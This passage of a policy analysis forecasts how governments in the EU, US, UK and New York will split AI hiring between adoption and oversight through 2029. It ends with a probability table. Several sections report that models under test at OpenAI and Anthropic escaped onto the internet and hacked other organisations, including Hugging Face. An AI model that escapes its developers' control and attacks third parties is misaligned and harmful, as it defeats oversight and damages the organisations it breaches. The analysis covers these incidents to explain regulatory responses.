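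Oversight's growth rate matters most and is the hardest to predict, because a single decision could set it. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) mentions a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would authorise $100 million a year for the centre. With IFP's allowances for overheads, that would pay for about 220 posts, almost as many as three years of doubling would produce. But nobody has formally introduced the bill, and Congress would still have to approve the money separately.

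Even that would leave adoption hiring far more people. For oversight to get half the new posts in the first scenario, its staff would have to almost quadruple every year and reach about 1,770 people, eight times as many as $100 million would pay for.

### The EU has a legal duty to supervise

A law can make oversight staffing grow faster by requiring a government to do testing that was previously optional. Legislators can ask a regulator why it neglected a legal duty, whereas few people outside a voluntary programme may notice if it shrinks.

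Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, and to request access to the models and evaluate them. It can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, and the EU can shut a company out of its market (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). Britain's AISI and America's CAISI have none of these powers.

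The office has grown by about 40% a year. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, counted around 85 staff in about December 2024, of whom around 30 were implementing the AI Act. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports more than 140 by June 2026, including over 40 in the safety unit. The June figures come from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, answering a member of parliament who asked whether the EU had the expertise to enforce its rules. A month later, Stan put the evaluation unit at 36 people. Departures or a different way of counting could explain the lower number.

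But a legal duty doesn't guarantee that posts will be filled. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the office had more than 125 staff in the autumn of 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 160. Virkkunen's figure the following June was "more than 140", so the office probably hired fewer people than it planned or lost some. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the office was still recruiting for it the following May (Euronews, 2025). Transformer reported in the autumn that the office still had no lead scientific adviser or head of the safety unit.

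Pay is one reason. The AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with very little tax. AISI's top technical salary was £145,000, or about $196,000 at the exchange rate Transformer used, so the AI Office pays less than its closest rival, as well as less than OpenAI. Its hiring also takes several months, and some candidates take other jobs while they wait, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. Every recruit must be an EU citizen, a limit that AISI's technical posts don't have.

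AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, though it had no law to enforce. An oversight body can therefore grow large without a legal duty, and money and freedom over hiring seem to matter at least as much. Oversight bodies also hire from one another, which does not increase the total number of people overseeing frontier developers. The AI Office hired Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI, and at least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025.

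The next round of recruitment is for enforcement. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates about 40 posts during 2027, mainly in the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit. McNeil reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These are probably the same posts, in which case few of the 38 could have started work by the time the new powers began.

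The call covers technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, but doesn't give the number of each. If half are technology specialists, the office will gain about 20 people who can test models. The office will consider strong general software engineers who can show an interest in AI, so some of the posts would suit people trained in adoption. The first contract lasts only one year and can be extended to a maximum of six years in total. Someone with a permanent job in Munich might hesitate to move to Brussels on those terms. The Commission can also postpone or cancel the recruitment, depending on the EU's budgets for 2027 and for 2028 to 2034.

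The office may soon need these people badly. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached the internet and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's attacked three organisations. In October, the Commission asked both developers for information, which *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called a first enforcement test. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission now plans formal investigations, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

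Each investigation needs a team of technical and legal staff. If each took eight people, two investigations would occupy 16, a heavy load for an office whose whole safety unit has a little over 40. The Commission could respond by hiring more people or by testing fewer new models. Because recruitment is so slow, it is more likely to test fewer models at first.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the two incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The office will have less to supervise and a weaker case for more staff if the companies win this argument. If the Commission wins, its duties will extend to models that nobody outside the developers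 has used, and testing those takes more expertise than reading published documents.

### The EU's own adoption programmes

The AI Office also promotes AI. The European Commission says one of the office's tasks is to support an "innovative ecosystem of trustworthy AI". Only two of the office's six units, AI Safety and Regulation and Compliance, focus mainly on enforcing rules. data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* lists the others as robotics and research excellence, AI for societal good, innovation and policy coordination, and AI in health and life sciences.

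According to EUbusiness, these units run or coordinate the AI Factories, a network of Digital Innovation Hubs that encourage the use of AI, and GenAI4EU, which helps develop generative models and build them into new products. Most of this work supports industry and research, not the Commission's own adoption of AI. The work competes with enforcement for posts in the same office, but it doesn't show how many AI engineers European governments employ.

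In the EU, national governments run the hospitals, tax offices and benefits agencies, so almost all public-sector adoption happens outside Brussels. The AI Office could easily give most of its new posts to enforcement in 2027. Comparing only those posts with Tech Force's would overstate Europe's commitment to oversight, because it would leave out the engineers working on adoption in 27 national governments.

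### New York begins with one full-time hire

American states can also create a legal duty to supervise frontier developers. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

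They will report to a new office called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), part of the state's financial regulator. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DIGIT has opened the register, which developers must join by 1 January. In September 2026 DIGIT hired its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company. In November the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a second unit to lead enforcement of the act. Its head, Cristy Phillips, comes from the attorney general's Economic Justice Division. Neither body seems to have published a staffing target.

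Only part of the second unit's work will be frontier oversight. StateScoop reports that the unit will also deal with scams, privacy, chatbots that fail to respond to suicidal users, and intimate images shared without consent.

The RAISE Act may need few staff because it makes developers assess themselves. If ten developers each filed four assessments a year and an official spent two weeks on each, the work would take about two people. Checking the assessments by testing the models would take a technical team, but the two appointments so far suggest that New York is building an office to review documents. The state amended the act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. This should let developers reuse much of their paperwork in both states, which also limits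 how many officials each state needs.

Most states are short of AI staff even for their own systems. A November 2026 survey by the association of state chief information officers found that at least 46 states had someone in charge of AI initiatives. But 75% of respondents called insufficient staffing a major challenge, and 56% had no dedicated AI budget. A governor with a few AI posts to fill will probably assign most of them to services the state already runs.

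The federal government could also stop the states from acting. President Trump's December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. State legislators oppose the Great American AI Act because it would override such laws, even though it would also give CAISSI its $100 million. The act could move oversight posts from the states to the federal government and probably increase the total, because New York and California have so few staff. But if Congress overrode the state laws and never voted the money, the states would lose oversight posts and no new federal ones would replace them.

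### Serious incidents create jobs on both sides

An incident makes a danger easier to explain to the people who approve hiring, and it gives regulators a case to investigate. The summer's escapes came up when New York Governor Kathy Hochul announced Gilman's appointment, and they are the reason for the EU's planned investigations. But these examples are weak evidence that incidents cause hiring, because the RAISE Act became law in 2025 and the EU had set the date of its new powers long before the attacks by OpenAI's models.

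Incidents do not always lead to more oversight staff, as the US federal government shows. In September, Trump responded to reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control by asking the companies for "tremendous self-policing", ABC News reported. CAISSI still had no vacancies in mid-November. Hiring seems to follow an incident only where someone already has the authority and money to hire oversight staff.

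A serious AI incident also leads governments to hire people to defend their own systems, work that already takes much of Britain's new "AI security" money. After a serious AI cyberattack, a government would probably want hundreds of defenders and a few dozen more evaluators. AI developers would want many of the same people, so salaries would rise just as public bodies began recruiting. Incidents are therefore likely to increase the number of oversight staff but have little effect on their share of new posts.

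### The Democratic Congress can vote money but not hire

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Their committees will be able to hold hearings, demand documents and write the spending bills. Hearings could make it harder for the administration to leave CAISSI without a permanent director.

More money for CAISI is plausible because it has support in both parties, and OpenAI has also called for more funding. The dispute is mostly about the amount. But Trump would have to sign the spending bill, unless two-thirds of each house voted to override him, and his officials would still decide whom to hire and when.

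The new Congress's first full-year budget will cover the fiscal year that begins in October 2027. If CAISSI then needed six months to recruit staff and complete their security checks, most would start work in 2028. An earlier spending deal could bring hiring forward, and CAISSI's parent agency could move money to it at any time. The new Congress is likely to help oversight, but slowly. It may also fund adoption, since Democrats have complained about the loss of federal technologists.

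### Outside auditors may take jobs out of government

Some of the growth in oversight may happen in private firms. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. The administration's minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the first auditors may start before they know exactly what to check.

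If the auditors test models, they will need the same specialists as CAISSI. If each of the six companies' auditors assigned ten technical people, that would be 60 posts, about twice CAISSI's likely staff. The audit firms can pay private-sector salaries and don't have to wait for Congress. Because the deadline is less than a month after the announcement, companies will probably sign contracts with existing firms, and most of the extra hiring will come in 2027.

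California is moving in the same direction. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a system of independent safety audits for AI models.

These jobs would not count as government hiring, and they could reduce it. Evaluators who might have joined CAISSI would go to the auditors instead, and a president who dislikes regulation could argue that the companies had already paid for the checks. But an auditor that depends on OpenAI for its fees has a reason to be lenient, so the government would need people who understood the tests well enough to check the auditor's work. According to ABC News, the administration has not explained how it will monitor what the companies do. Without such monitoring, the Accord will probably slightly slow the growth of oversight in government. If a law later made the audits compulsory, somebody would have to approve and inspect the auditors,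 and CAISSI would be an obvious candidate.

### AI agents may reduce demand for adoption engineers

AI agents that write software could slow adoption hiring, because a department that needed ten engineers to rebuild a service might manage with four. Cognition (2026), which makes a coding agent called Devin, wrote that among teams using it "engineering capacity is no longer the bottleneck". That claim promotes Cognition's own product, and in the same announcement Cognition and the government's National Design Studio sought engineers for six months of work on federal software. There is plenty of work for them, since the government has more than 29,000 outdated websites.

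The effect on jobs depends on whether the number of projects grows faster than each engineer's output. If agents triple an engineer's output, agencies need a third fewer engineers to take on twice as many projects, and a third more to take on four times as many. Organisations usually ask for more software when it gets cheaper, but budgets and security approvals limit how much a government can take on, and agents cannot shorten the wait for a security clearance.

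There is no sign yet that agents have reduced federal recruitment. In November, OPM told FedScoop that Tech Force was hiring on a rolling basis. The kind of recruit may change before the number does, since an agency with good coding agents has less need for beginners who write routine code and more need for people who can decide what to build and check the result. A later Tech Force cohort could therefore be smaller and more experienced.

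Agents can do some oversight work too, such as building test infrastructure and reading logs, but evaluators also have more to test as models improve. Agents will therefore probably slow adoption hiring more than oversight hiring. Oversight's share of hiring would then rise, as in the second scenario, even if governments hired no extra evaluators.

### Forecast to the end of 2029

The probabilities below are judgements based on this evidence. They do not come from the sources or directly from the model.

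| Place | Outcome by the end of 2029 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Adoption gets most of the new government AI posts | 95% |
| UK | AISI has at least 150 technical staff | 50% |
| US | Adoption gets most of the new federal AI posts | 97% |
| US | CAISSI has at least 60 staff | 55% |
| US | CAISSI has at least 200 staff | 10% |
| EU | Adoption gets most of the new AI posts in EU bodies and national governments together | 95% |
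| EU | The AI Office's safety and compliance units have at least 40 more people than in mid-2026 | 60% |

In Britain, the AI Taskforce supports adoption, and any department, council or hospital could hire for it. AISI's early growth will be hard to repeat. The October money could raise its yearly funding by about 36%, while 150 technical staff would be about 50% more than it has now. Salaries are a small part of the budget, so AISI could afford these people if computing didn't use up the new money. A British law giving AISI duties like the AI Office's would raise the chance of this growth well above half.

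In the United States, the administration's request for CAISSI would pay for about 62 people, so the centre is slightly more likely than not to reach 60 staff. It could fall short because it has lost two directors in a year and would have to compete for recruits with both developers and their new auditors. Reaching 200 would take close to the full $100 million, spent well. Adoption could lose its majority of new federal AI posts only if Tech Force collapsed and agencies stopped hiring other AI staff while CAISSI grew fast.

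The EU has the strongest reason to hire overseers, since its law will still apply after public attention fades. The AI Office has already invited applications for about 40 enforcement posts, so it could reach the target if one round of recruitment succeeds and it replaces enough of the people who leave. Its low pay, short contracts and past delays make that far from certain. The budget for 2028 to 2034 will determine whether the office can keep the people it recruits in 2027.
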